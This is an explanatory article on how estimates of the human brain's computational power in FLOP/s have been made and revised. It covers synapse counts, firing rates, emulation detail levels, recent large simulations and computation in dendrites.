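# How revisions in neuroscience have moved estimates of the brain's computational power

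## What it means to measure a brain in operations per second

A brain compute estimate is a figure for how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough for a computer to do what a human brain does, given the right software. Engineers, neuroscientists and futurists have offered such figures for decades, and their answers differ by a factor of about a billion. Most start from a simple picture: cells called neurons send electrical pulses to one another across junctions called synapses, and a computer has to do a little arithmetic for each pulse that arrives at a synapse. Neuroscientists have since found computation inside the branches of single neurons, signaling by cells that are not neurons, and lasting traces of experience outside the synapses. Each finding could mean that the older figures were too low. This also matters for some forecasts of advanced AI, which use a brain estimate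 as an input.

The most extensive treatment is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), an investigation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, thought it more likely than not that 1e15 operations per second are enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 are needed. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter. The notation 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, and each increase of one in the number after the "e" is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude.

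### Neurons, synapses and glia

A neuron receives signals mainly through its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body. A single long fiber, the axon, carries signals away from the cell body and splits at its far end into terminals that meet other cells. Pumps in the neuron's membrane keep charged atoms such as sodium and potassium at different concentrations inside and outside the cell, and the difference produces a voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals push this voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and the voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the terminals.

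A synapse is where a terminal meets another neuron, across a gap of about 20 nanometers. A spike reaching the terminal can cause it to release chemicals called neurotransmitters, which drift across the gap and open channels on the receiving neuron, changing its voltage. The probability of release is below 10% at some terminals and above 90% at others. Neuroscientists often summarize the expected size of the effect in one number, the synaptic strength or weight, which changes with experience. Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse", and most estimates count these events.

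The brain's other cells are mostly glia. Biologists long regarded them as support cells that feed, insulate and clean up after neurons, though some also wrap around synapses and respond to activity there.

*The uniqueness of the human brain* gives the usual count of 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex (the folded outer layer), and 84 billion other cells. The figure of 86 billion is misleadingly precise. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains, which supports only an average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same technique, gave an average of about 67 billion, and nobody has explained the discrepancy. This uncertainty hardly affects estimates of compute, because the extremes of Goriely's range, 61 and 99 billion, differ by a factor of 1.6, and people who make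 such estimates usually round to 1e11.

Synapses are a more serious problem because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Most estimates Carlsmith found give each neuron 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, for a total between 1e14 and 1e15. *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* puts the average cortical neuron at about 7,000 and the total at 1.5e14, near the bottom of that range. Any method that multiplies by the number of synapses therefore has that tenfold uncertainty. The ratio of glia to neurons also varies from place to place. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* found 1.5 glial cells per neuron in a patch of human temporal cortex, compared with 0.4 in the mouse tissue studied.

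### Counting operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. The amount of computation in a task is measured in FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. ResNet-152, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, uses about 1e10 FLOP per picture, so running it on ten pictures a second takes about 1e11 FLOP/s.

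Carlsmith compared the brain with a V100, a graphics chip that cost around $10,000 in 2020 and performs up to 1e14 FLOP/s, and with the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which performs 4e17. Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, 1e15 FLOP/s, is the nominal output of ten V100s. For more recent, larger machines, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 1.5e18 FLOP/s for the supercomputer El Capitan and a theoretical peak above 1e20, at low numerical precision, for xAI's Colossus cluster.

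An estimate of the brain's computational power in FLOP/s is a claim that a computer with that many FLOP/s could produce the same results as the brain, by whatever method. It does not imply that neurons do arithmetic.

### Sufficient, simulated and equivalent compute

People who ask how much computing power a brain has may be asking any of three things, and the answers can differ by many orders of magnitude.

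Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be *sufficient* for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, where a task is a relation between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is reading a description of a hard software problem and writing working code for it within an hour. His standard does not depend on whether the computer is conscious or resembles a brain inside.

He explains the logic with a bridge. Suppose you want to know whether you have enough bricks to build a bridge across a river, and the only bridge you know of is made of steel. You could work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel and conclude that 100,000 are enough. The minimum is then no higher than 100,000, but you do not know how much lower it is, because you have studied one bridge and not the limits of bridge-building. The brain is likewise one solution to the problem of intelligent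 behavior. Evolution arrived at it under tight limits on energy, volume and the speed of its parts, and could not start again from scratch. A programmer without those constraints might need much less computing power.

The minimum computing power needed to match the brain may be lower than an estimate of what would suffice, but how much lower is open to dispute. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's investigation, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, a good estimate of what suffices also roughly indicates the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

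The difference between a sufficient amount of computation and the minimum amount affects how to interpret any discovery about the brain. Suppose someone argues that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough because a computer could copy what neurons do at that speed, and neuroscientists then find that neurons do more. The finding undermines the argument, but it doesn't show that 1e15 FLOP/s is too little, since a program that works differently might still match the brain at that speed. Evidence of biological complexity raises estimates of the computation needed to copy the brain's method, but it bears only indirectly on the computation needed to match the brain's results.

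Simulating the biology is a different task, and the computing power it requires depends on how much detail the modeler wants. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a range of 1e15 to 1e30 FLOP/s from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who also gave a figure of 1e43 for tracking the random behavior of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, attendees leaned toward a level of detail between networks of spiking neurons (1e18) and all of the cell's small-molecule chemistry (1e25). Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "emulation", which is what most people mean by simulating a brain, for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes and effects. They use "simulation" for a model that only matches the brain's outputs, such as a language model trained on someone's diary that writes in the same style.

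If a brain emulation behaved like a person, the FLOP/s needed to run it would be enough for the tasks a person can do, but could be far more than those tasks require. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, a chip known to perform 1e14 FLOP/s. A program that modeled the chip transistor by transistor would need far more than that to reproduce the same calculations. Someone who took the larger figure as the chip's capacity would overestimate the chip, and could make the same mistake about a brain.

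The remaining figure, and the most common in popular accounts, is how many FLOP/s the brain is *equivalent* to. Carlsmith thinks this question is ill-posed until the person asking says what they want to know. They might want the fewest FLOP/s that could do the brain's tasks, which nobody knows how to derive. They might want the fewest for a program that works the way the brain works, but then someone has to decide how close the resemblance must be, and there is no natural cutoff. Even an early microprocessor running a video game, which engineers designed and fully understand, can be described in terms of transistors, logic gates or whole arithmetic units, and each description implies a different count. Or they might want the FLOP/s needed by the first such program that people will actually build. That is the most useful number for a forecaster, but brain anatomy gives only weak evidence about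 it.

Equating a brain with a number of operations per second does less harm when the figure is openly declared a convention. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which expresses the computing capacity of civilizations in brains, sets one brain at 1e16 FLOP/s. It gives the range in the literature as 1e15 to 1e17 and describes the result as "an interpretable reference unit".

### What the figure leaves out

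An estimate of the brain's compute describes what it takes to run a finished system. Training one takes far more computation. ResNet-152 needs about 1e10 FLOP to classify a picture, but its developers used about 1e19 to train it, a billion times as much. Training means running the system over and over while adjusting it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played roughly five million games against itself during training. A computer with enough FLOP/s to run a program as capable as a brain may therefore be useless for that purpose, because nobody has had the resources to train the program. The two amounts are still linked, since a system that needs more computation for each run also needs more for the millions of runs in training.

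Learning slightly complicates the distinction between running a brain and developing one. A brain keeps changing its synapses while it works, so an estimate of the computation needed to run it has to include some arithmetic for those changes, but not the evolution and upbringing that produced the adult brain.

Carlsmith left out memory and bandwidth, the speed at which a machine moves data, for another reason. He wanted to isolate one quantity, so he assumed that the computer has enough of everything else to keep its arithmetic units busy. He acknowledges that this is an idealization and that FLOP/s are often not the limiting factor in brain modeling. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he could not store its synaptic strengths, which would have filled 10,000 terabytes, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. By Carlsmith's numbers,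 ten V100s supply 1e15 FLOP/s, but storing the brain's synaptic strengths at about one byte per synapse would take the on-chip memory of 3,000 to 30,000 V100s.

The imbalance has been growing. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak FLOP/s have roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth of links between chips by 1.4. They name memory capacity and those links, rather than raw processing power, as the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain. A FLOP/s figure is therefore not enough to identify a computer that could run such a simulation, but it provides a common scale for comparing claims about how much the brain's cells compute.

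### The test of added cost

Carlsmith estimates the brain's computation by adding up what three processes require: ordinary signaling between neurons by spikes and synapses, learning, and every other way brain cells influence one another. He reasons that what happens inside a cell can affect behavior only by changing the signals the cell sends to others, so a model that reproduces those signals accurately can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry.

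A discovery can therefore transform neuroscience without changing the estimate. The estimate depends on how much computation a mechanism adds to what is already counted for ordinary signaling, not on whether the mechanism matters to the brain, which it often plainly does. Oxytocin, for example, is one of the larger signaling molecules that neurons release into the space between cells, and it has well-known effects on behavior. A neuron that makes it releases about one packet every few seconds. If all 1e11 neurons in the brain did the same, they would release about 3e10 packets per second, compared with the 1e13 to 1e15 spikes that Carlsmith estimates arrive at synapses each second. A careful count would also include the many cells that each release reaches, but those cells receive the same signal, so a model could track its local concentration instead of each delivery.

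Estimates of the brain's computational power are uncertain by orders of magnitude, so a finding has to imply a large change in computation to shift them noticeably. If the estimate is 1e15 FLOP/s, a newly discovered mechanism that needs 1e14 FLOP/s adds 10%, which is within the margin of error. To raise the total tenfold, the mechanism would have to need nine times as much computation as everything already counted. A finding can also change how much computation is attributed to events already in the estimate. If each spike through a synapse turned out to need 100 FLOP instead of the one assumed, the estimate for signaling would rise a hundredfold, even if the number of spikes stayed the same.

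Carlsmith estimates how much computation a mechanism probably requires by asking how fast it acts, how precisely it targets individual cells, how common it is, and how good the evidence is that it affects performance in a living animal. Slow, diffuse or rare signals should require less computation. These are rules of thumb, and some of the experts he interviewed questioned them. The neuroscientist Eve Marder pointed out that the neat separation between fast and slow processes partly reflects the limits of experiments and models, and that the two interact in real neural circuits. Adam Marblestone, another of Carlsmith's advisers, could not rule out that slow processes are numerous enough to require substantial computation in total.

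Much depends on where one places the burden of proof. Some researchers start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that any of it can safely be left out. A complete working model of even a small nervous system would help settle the matter, because researchers could remove mechanisms one at a time and see when the behavior broke down. The obvious candidate is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and a wiring diagram dating from 1986. In 2020, no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 models could reproduce specific behaviors, but that researchers still didn't know which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

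## Estimates that count spikes arriving at synapses

Most people who estimate the brain's computational power simulate nothing. They pick one kind of event, the arrival of a spike at a synapse, decide how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce its effect, and multiply by the number of such events each second:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per spike through synapse

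These estimates use the firing rate because each time a neuron fires, it sends a spike to all the synapses along its axon. If neurons fire once per second on average, and those with many synapses fire about as often as those with few, the average synapse receives about one spike per second.

Carlsmith uses 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Multiplying these ranges gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses per second. At 1 FLOP per spike, this requires 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s. At 100 FLOP per spike, the top of the range rises to 1e17.

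### The cost of one spike

The argument for 1 FLOP is that an arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synaptic weight, and a computer can model that with one addition. Artificial neural networks use two operations because they multiply each input by a weight before adding it. That multiplication is unnecessary for a spike, which either arrives or doesn't.

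Treating each spike as a single addition leaves out the timing of its effect. Channels at the synapse open and close over several milliseconds, so the effect on the voltage rises and fades. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike for this response in 2010. Two of the experts Carlsmith interviewed thought a model could summarize the time course with little computation or leave it out. Synapses also release neurotransmitter at random, which a computer can probably imitate by drawing from a simple distribution, although the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought it was still unclear whether the brain uses this randomness in more complicated ways. Carlsmith's 100 FLOP per spike covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves a margin for whatever else the simple model misses. Nobody has measured how many FLOP a spike requires, and this uncertainty accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude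 in his range.

The formula also omits the computation that determines whether the receiving neuron fires. The brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron, but a typical simulation updates each neuron at least 1,000 times per second and a synapse only when a spike arrives, 0.1 to 1 times per second. The total numbers of neuron and synapse updates are therefore roughly similar. The simplest common model, the integrate-and-fire neuron, sums its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Izhikevich's 2004 count puts it at 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the channels in the membrane, requires about 1.2e6 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1.2e17 for the brain. The bottom of Carlsmith's range is therefore reachable only if a computer can update neurons with less computation, or less often, than these models do.

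Carlsmith intends his range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s to cover both ordinary signaling and learning, and calls it plausible rather than established. His median for a model of this type is about 1e15 FLOP/s, and he thinks that figure is more likely than not to be enough by any method. He finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones, but warns that the experts who agreed to speak to him may also have favored lower numbers.

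### Sixty years of estimates

In a 1958 book, the mathematician John von Neumann counted the signals that neurons could handle and ignored synapses. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle and the chip designer Carver Mead counted events at synapses around 1990, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Sarpeshkar later did the same. The table gives their inputs as quoted in Carlsmith's notes and in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

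| Estimate | Units counted | Events per second, each | Work per event | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann 1958 | 1e10 neurons | 14 | 1 bit | 1e11 bits/s |
| Merkle 1989 | 1e15 synapses | 10 | 1 synapse operation | 1e16 operations/s |
| Mead 1990 | 1e16 synapses | 10 | 1 "complex operation" | 1e16 operations/s |
| Bostrom 1998 | 5e14 synapses | 100 | 5 bits | 1e17 operations/s |
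| Kurzweil 1999 | 1e14 synapses | 200 | 1 calculation | 2e16 calculations/s |
| Kurzweil 2005, upper bound | 1e14 synapses | 200 | 1,000 calculations | 1e19 calculations/s |
| Sarpeshkar 2010, lower bound | 2.4e14 synapses | 5 | 50 to 60 FLOP (implied) | 6e16 FLOP/s |
| Carlsmith 2020 | 1e14 to 1e15 synapses | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 FLOP | 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s |

Several of these totals are close to 1e16 partly by accident. Merkle assumed ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil did in 1999, but Kurzweil assumed they were active twenty times as often. If every author had used 1 Hz and one operation per spike, the totals of Merkle, Bostrom, Kurzweil and Sarpeshkar would fall between 1e14 and 1e15, a range that reflects only the uncertainty about the number of synapses. Most of the remaining spread in the published totals comes from firing rates and from the work assigned to each event, including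 Kurzweil's factor of 1,000 for interactions in dendrites.

Estimates also differ in how they convert bits into operations. Bostrom assumed that each signal carries 5 bits and counted every bit as an operation. Robert Freitas, in a 1996 estimate, started with 1e14 bits per second and divided by 64, the word length of a supercomputer, to get about 1e12 operations per second. The choice of convention alone changes an estimate by a factor of 64.

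Some of the published figures also contain apparent arithmetic errors. Mead's estimate is 1e16, but his inputs multiply to 1e17. Sandberg and Bostrom list 1.2e18 FLOP/s for a brain of Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with 10,000 compartments each, but this figure seems to treat Izhikevich's operations per millisecond as operations per second. The corrected total would be 1.2e21. Secondary accounts sometimes disagree too. For a 2006 estimate based on microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells, Carlsmith reports 1e21 FLOP/s and Sandberg and Bostrom report 1e28.

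More recent authors who need a figure have tended to borrow one. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses a convention of 1e16.

### How often neurons fire

The case for correcting the firing rate is stronger than for any other input. Each spike lets charged atoms into the cell, and pumps must then use energy to move them out again, so the brain's energy supply limits how often its neurons can fire. In 2003 Peter Lennie used this reasoning to estimate that neurons in the human cortex fire at an average of 0.16 Hz, or about one spike every six seconds. When he chose values that all tended to understate the energy a spike uses, the estimate rose only to 0.94 Hz. As Carlsmith reports, Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 Hz would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 Hz more than the whole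 body uses. If energy use rises in proportion to the firing rate, Bostrom's 100 Hz would take more than seven times the energy the whole body uses.

Some neurons can reach the older figures. In slices of human cortex, the maximum firing rates of certain fast-firing cells averaged 338 Hz. But an estimate of total computation needs the average rate over all neurons at all times. Experiments can easily overstate that average because an electrode is more likely to find an active cell. Shy Shoham and colleagues argued in 2005 that recordings miss large numbers of nearly silent neurons. By one estimate they cite, these make up more than 90% of the cells in a cat's primary visual cortex.

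Replacing Bostrom's 100 Hz with Lennie's 0.16 Hz lowers the product of Bostrom's inputs from 2.5e17 to 4e14. Using 0.16 Hz in Kurzweil's 1999 estimate lowers it from 2e16 to 1.6e13.

Lennie's estimate applies to the cortex, which has only 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and some cells elsewhere, such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, fire much more often. The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use 1 to 10 Hz, while AI Impacts, a research group that studies questions relevant to AI forecasting, guessed 0.1 to 2 Hz. An average of 10 Hz would raise the top of Carlsmith's range from 1e17 to 1e18, but Lennie's estimate would have to be off by one or two orders of magnitude. A spike also uses more energy if the neuron has 10,000 synapses, so the highest synapse count may be incompatible with the highest firing rate, in which case the top of the range is too high.

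### How precisely a synapse stores its strength

Researchers have also revised their view of how many distinct strengths a synapse can have. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues compared the sizes of synapses in tissue from a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, and concluded that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable strengths (2 to the power 4.7). *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* misreports the result as 4.7 distinguishable states, which would be a little over 2 bits.

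Most earlier figures were lower. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates of slightly under 1 bit per synapse from theoretical models of memory networks, 3 to 5 bits from arguments based on the geometry of neurons, and 0.25 bits from a model fitted to Purkinje cells. These figures don't all measure the same thing, because the number of strengths a synapse can take is different from the amount a network can usefully store in it. Later work has supported Bartol's use of size as a stand-in for strength. In a study that Zanichelli and colleagues describe as a landmark, Holler and colleagues (2021) recorded from connected neurons in mouse cortex, examined the same synapses under an electron microscope, and found that size reliably predicted strength. On the number of bits, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in 2019 only that graded strengths would take "a few".

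The number of strengths a synapse can have doesn't change the number of operations much. If synapses turned out to have 26 strengths instead of two, a computer would still perform one addition per spike, though on a slightly longer number. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, and Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be adequate for a synapse. The total changes only in estimates that, like Bostrom's in 1998, multiply by the number of bits. Precision has more effect on how much memory a computer needs.

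### The emulation ladder of 2008

The widest range in the literature, from 1e15 to 1e43 FLOP/s, comes from varying how much biological detail a computer would copy. Sandberg and Bostrom did not know which level of detail a working emulation would need, so they estimated the computing power required at many levels. Each estimate combined the number of items a computer would have to track, the amount of arithmetic each item needs at every time step, and the number of steps per second.

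| Level of detail | Items tracked | FLOP per item per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 1e13 connections | 1 | 1e2 | 1e15 |
| Spiking neural network | 1e15 synapses | 10 | 1e3 | 1e18 |
| Electrophysiology | 1e15 compartments | 1e3 | 1e4 | 1e22 |
| Metabolome (small molecules) | 1e18 concentrations | 1e3 | 1e4 | 1e25 |
| Proteome (proteins as well) | 1e19 concentrations | 1e3 | 1e4 | 1e26 |
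| States of protein complexes | 1e20 states | 1e3 | 1e4 | 1e27 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 1e21 quantities | 1e3 | 1e6 | 1e30 |
| Single molecules | 1e25 molecules | 1e3 | 1e15 | 1e43 |

A compartment is a short piece of a neuron with its own voltage, so the electrophysiology level captures what happens along the branches. Of the 28 orders of magnitude between the top and bottom rows, 13 come from shorter time steps, 12 from tracking more items, and 3 from more arithmetic per item.

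The spiking-network row uses nearly the same picture of the brain as the spike-counting formula, but its total is much higher. (Carlsmith noticed that the row's inputs actually multiply to 1e19.) The total is higher mainly because Sandberg and Bostrom update every synapse 1,000 times per second whether or not a spike has arrived, while Carlsmith counts only spikes, which arrive 0.1 to 1 times per second. This difference accounts for a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The row also assumes more computation per synapse, at 10 FLOP.

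Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that event-driven simulation, in which the computer updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, reduces the total computation by several orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller when a dense network fires a lot, because the computer must track so many events. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to simulate this way because their voltages change continuously, and few programs for graphics chips support the technique.

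### Where recent simulations sit

The largest simulations so far use simple neurons. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. It simulates the brain at the spiking-network level and at full human scale, though its synapse count is at the bottom of the usual range. The connections between regions follow brain scans, but the program draws individual synapses at random and never changes their strengths, so the model cannot learn. To save memory, the program recreates synapses as needed instead of storing them, as Izhikevich did in his 2005 simulation of 100 billion neurons. His 27 processors took 50 days to simulate one second.

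CerebroSim sustained 2.4e16 FLOP/s, which measures how fast the machine worked rather than how much computation the brain requires. The main computation took about 48 minutes, but Feng and colleagues do not say how many seconds of brain activity it covered, so nobody can calculate from these figures the FLOP/s needed to keep pace with a real brain. The part of the machine that ran the model has a nominal capacity of about 2.2e18 FLOP/s, and the program used roughly 1% of it. Delivering spikes takes little arithmetic but requires fetching a lot of data from scattered places in memory.

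A mouse simulation from 2025 allows a better calculation. A team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions modeled the whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the model includes the neurons' branches and how electrical signals flow across their membranes, which puts it at the electrophysiology level. Feng and colleagues estimate that it ran at 7.3e15 FLOP/s, and a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), reports that simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds. If both figures describe the same run, each simulated second took about 2.3e17 FLOP, or 9 million per synapse. At the same rate per synapse, a human brain with 1e14 to 1e15 synapses would need about 1e21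 to 1e22 FLOP/s.

An older simulation gives a similar estimate. In 2006 Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated 22 million neurons of six compartments each, with 11 billion synapses, on an IBM machine with a nominal 1.15e13 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom report that one second of activity took 5,942 seconds to compute. That is about 6 million FLOP per synapse for each simulated second, which implies between 6e20 and 6e21 FLOP/s for a human brain. Both results are close to the 1e22 that Sandberg and Bostrom assigned to this level. They measure how much computation current methods use, including inefficiencies, and don't show whether a brain's abilities depend on that much detail.

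The online summary by Zanichelli and colleagues estimates that a human-scale emulation would need about 1e19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 million gigabytes of memory. Their calculations cover neuron models ranging from simple integrate-and-fire to five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, and leave out long-term learning. A May 2026 article from the Allen Institute says that emulating a human brain would take something like an entire data center, and that success is probably a few decades away. Computing power is only part of the problem, since researchers also lack recordings and wiring diagrams for large brains.

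Models of whole populations of neurons, the least computationally demanding level of detail, remain in use. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) argues for them because researchers often need to run a model many times with different settings, or fit it to an individual patient, and large spiking simulations require too much computation for that.

### Why the totals moved

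Merkle estimated 1e16 operations per second in 1989, and Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was 1e15 FLOP/s, one order of magnitude lower. Merkle's synapse count is at the top of Carlsmith's range, and changing his firing rate from 10 Hz to 1 Hz is enough to produce Carlsmith's figure. The fall from Bostrom's 1e17 also comes mostly from the firing rate. These corrections to the firing rate rest on evidence about energy use and on better recordings, and they lowered the estimated computing power needed to match the brain.

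The much larger numbers are usually estimates of the computation needed to copy the brain's internal workings, rather than to match what it does. Kurzweil's 1e19 was an upper bound for simulating a particular person's brain closely enough to preserve the personality, and in the same book he estimated 1e14 to 1e15 for matching what brain regions do. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures and the 1e19 of Zanichelli and colleagues are also for copying the brain's internal workings. These numbers rise when listed by date with Merkle's, but new findings about neurons explain little of the increase.

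Discoveries about what a neuron computes have had little effect on the totals in the first table, with one exception. In 2005, Kurzweil multiplied his estimate by 1,000 to allow for computation in dendrites, when the evidence for it was much weaker than it is now. Revisions of the firing rate have lowered Merkle's and Bostrom's estimates by smaller factors.

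## What dendrites were found to do

The integrate-and-fire model behind most spike counts is a point neuron, which adds up all of a cell's inputs in one place and leaves out the cell's shape. In pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, dendrites can extend more than a millimeter from a cell body about 10 micrometers wide. Since the 1950s neuroscientists have found several ways in which dendrites do more than carry signals to the cell body. If they did only that, the point neuron would leave out little.

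### Branches as leaky cables

Wilfrid Rall worked out how inputs would combine if dendrites were passive, like leaky electrical cables. Some of the current that enters at a synapse escapes through the membrane as it flows along the branch. The rest arrives late and spread out in time, because it has to charge each stretch of membrane it passes. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues, 2020) reports that in slices of human cortex, a steady voltage shrinks to 37% of its size for every 195 micrometers it travels toward the cell body. At that rate less than 5% is left after 600 micrometers, and brief signals fade faster.

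A point neuron can imitate the loss of signal from distant synapses by giving them smaller weights, but interactions between inputs are harder to imitate. Each open channel drives the local voltage toward a fixed level, and the closer the voltage already is to that level, the less current flows. Two neighboring inputs on a passive branch therefore have less effect than the sum of their separate effects, while two on different branches add up almost fully.

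The order of inputs also affects the voltage at the cell body. If inputs arrive one after another from the tip of a branch inward, the early ones have farther to travel, so their effects reach the cell body at nearly the same time as those of the later ones, and the peak voltage is higher than if the same inputs ran outward. *Discrimination and learning of temporal input sequences in a cerebellar Purkinje cell* notes in its discussion of Rall that a passive cable can distinguish the two directions only if the inputs are a few milliseconds apart.

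### Local spikes and the NMDA receptor

Dendrites can produce electrical spikes of their own, so they are not passive. Their membranes contain voltage-gated channels like those that produce a spike at the cell body. When enough inputs arrive close together, the local voltage rises and channels open, letting in sodium or calcium. This raises the voltage further, which opens more channels. The resulting dendritic spike may make the cell body fire or may die out on the branch. The review *Two-Photon Uncaging of Glutamate* credits Rodolfo Llinás and Mutsuyuki Sugimori with the first report of such local effects, in 1980.

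Spikes also travel backward, from the cell body into the dendrites. Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, timed these back-propagating spikes in anesthetized mice. The spikes arrived after about 1.5 milliseconds at 50 micrometers and 4 milliseconds at 280, and shrank along the way. They matter for learning because they provide a local signal at the synapse that the cell has fired. When one coincides with certain dendritic inputs, it can also set off a burst of further spikes at the cell body.

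Much of the interaction between neighboring inputs depends on the NMDA receptor, one of the receptors for glutamate, the brain's main excitatory neurotransmitter. At a neuron's resting voltage, a magnesium ion blocks the receptor's channel, so glutamate alone lets little current through. If other inputs have already raised the local voltage, the magnesium leaves and current flows. This raises the voltage further and unblocks more receptors nearby, so the effect of one input depends on whether its neighbors are active.

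In 2006, Sonia Gasparini and Jeffrey Magee used a laser to release glutamate at chosen spots on a dendrite. Several inputs within 20 micrometers of one another produced a response larger than their sum if they arrived together. The same number spread over more than 100 micrometers simply added up. Active dendrites can therefore amplify clustered inputs, which passive ones would weaken.

### The same inputs, clustered and scattered

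*How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) gives an example with invented probabilities. A neuron has six inputs, three on each of two branches, and a branch contributes only if all three of its inputs are active at once. The cell fires with probability 0.06 if neither branch contributes, 0.46 if one does, and 0.86 if both do. Activating inputs 1, 2 and 3, which share a branch, raises the probability to 0.46, but activating 1, 2 and 4 leaves it at 0.06 because input 4 is on the other branch. Activating four inputs, two on each branch, also leaves it at 0.06.

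A point neuron that fires more readily the larger its weighted sum cannot reproduce this, whatever its weights. It would need a larger sum for both 1-2-3 and 4-5-6 than for either 1-2-4 or 3-5-6. But each pair of patterns uses every input once, so the two sums in each pair add up to the same total. The sums for 1-2-3 and 4-5-6 therefore cannot both be larger than those for 1-2-4 and 3-5-6.

The example also shows how coarse measurement can hide such interactions. A model in which each input has a separate effect captures 55% of the information that the six inputs carry about firing. When Dehghani replaced the inputs with a single summary variable for the cell body, an equally simple model captured 98.9% of the information that this variable retained, because the summary had discarded most of the interactions. A point neuron model that predicts coarse recordings well is therefore weak evidence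 that the branches only add their inputs.

Some active channels may nevertheless make a neuron more like a point neuron. Carlsmith reports an argument from the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith that certain active mechanisms "linearize" inputs by amplifying signals from distant synapses just enough to offset the loss along the branch. Each input then affects the cell body much as if it had arrived there directly. If so, a model without dendrites could leave these channels out.

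Offsetting a loss cannot explain every active mechanism, because some make inputs have more effect together than apart. Neurons of the same type can also differ in how they combine inputs. *Variable Dendritic Integration in Hippocampal CA3 Pyramidal Neurons* reports that in slices of CA3, a part of the hippocampus, six of eleven dendrites added scattered inputs linearly and the other five did not.

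### Sensitivity to the order of inputs

In *Dendritic Discrimination of Temporal Input Sequences*, Branco, Clark and Häusser (2010) tested whether the order of inputs affects a neuron's response, a question Rall's cable models had raised. They used cortical neurons in slices of rodent brain. According to Medical Xpress' *Single neurons can detect sequences* (2010), they filled a neuron with fluorescent dye to make its branches visible, then aimed a laser at small spots along one dendrite to activate groups of inputs in different orders. The same inputs produced different responses at the cell body depending on their order, and sequences running toward the cell body consistently produced the larger voltage.

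The explanation involves both NMDA receptors and the tapering of the branch. Near the tip the dendrite is thin, so a given current produces a large local voltage. An inward sequence starts there, and the voltage from its first inputs spreads along the branch and partly unblocks the NMDA receptors that the next inputs will use. An outward sequence starts where the branch is thicker and the same current changes the voltage less, so its first inputs do less to unblock the receptors for later ones. Branco and his colleagues also reproduced the effect in a computer model of a rat neuron.

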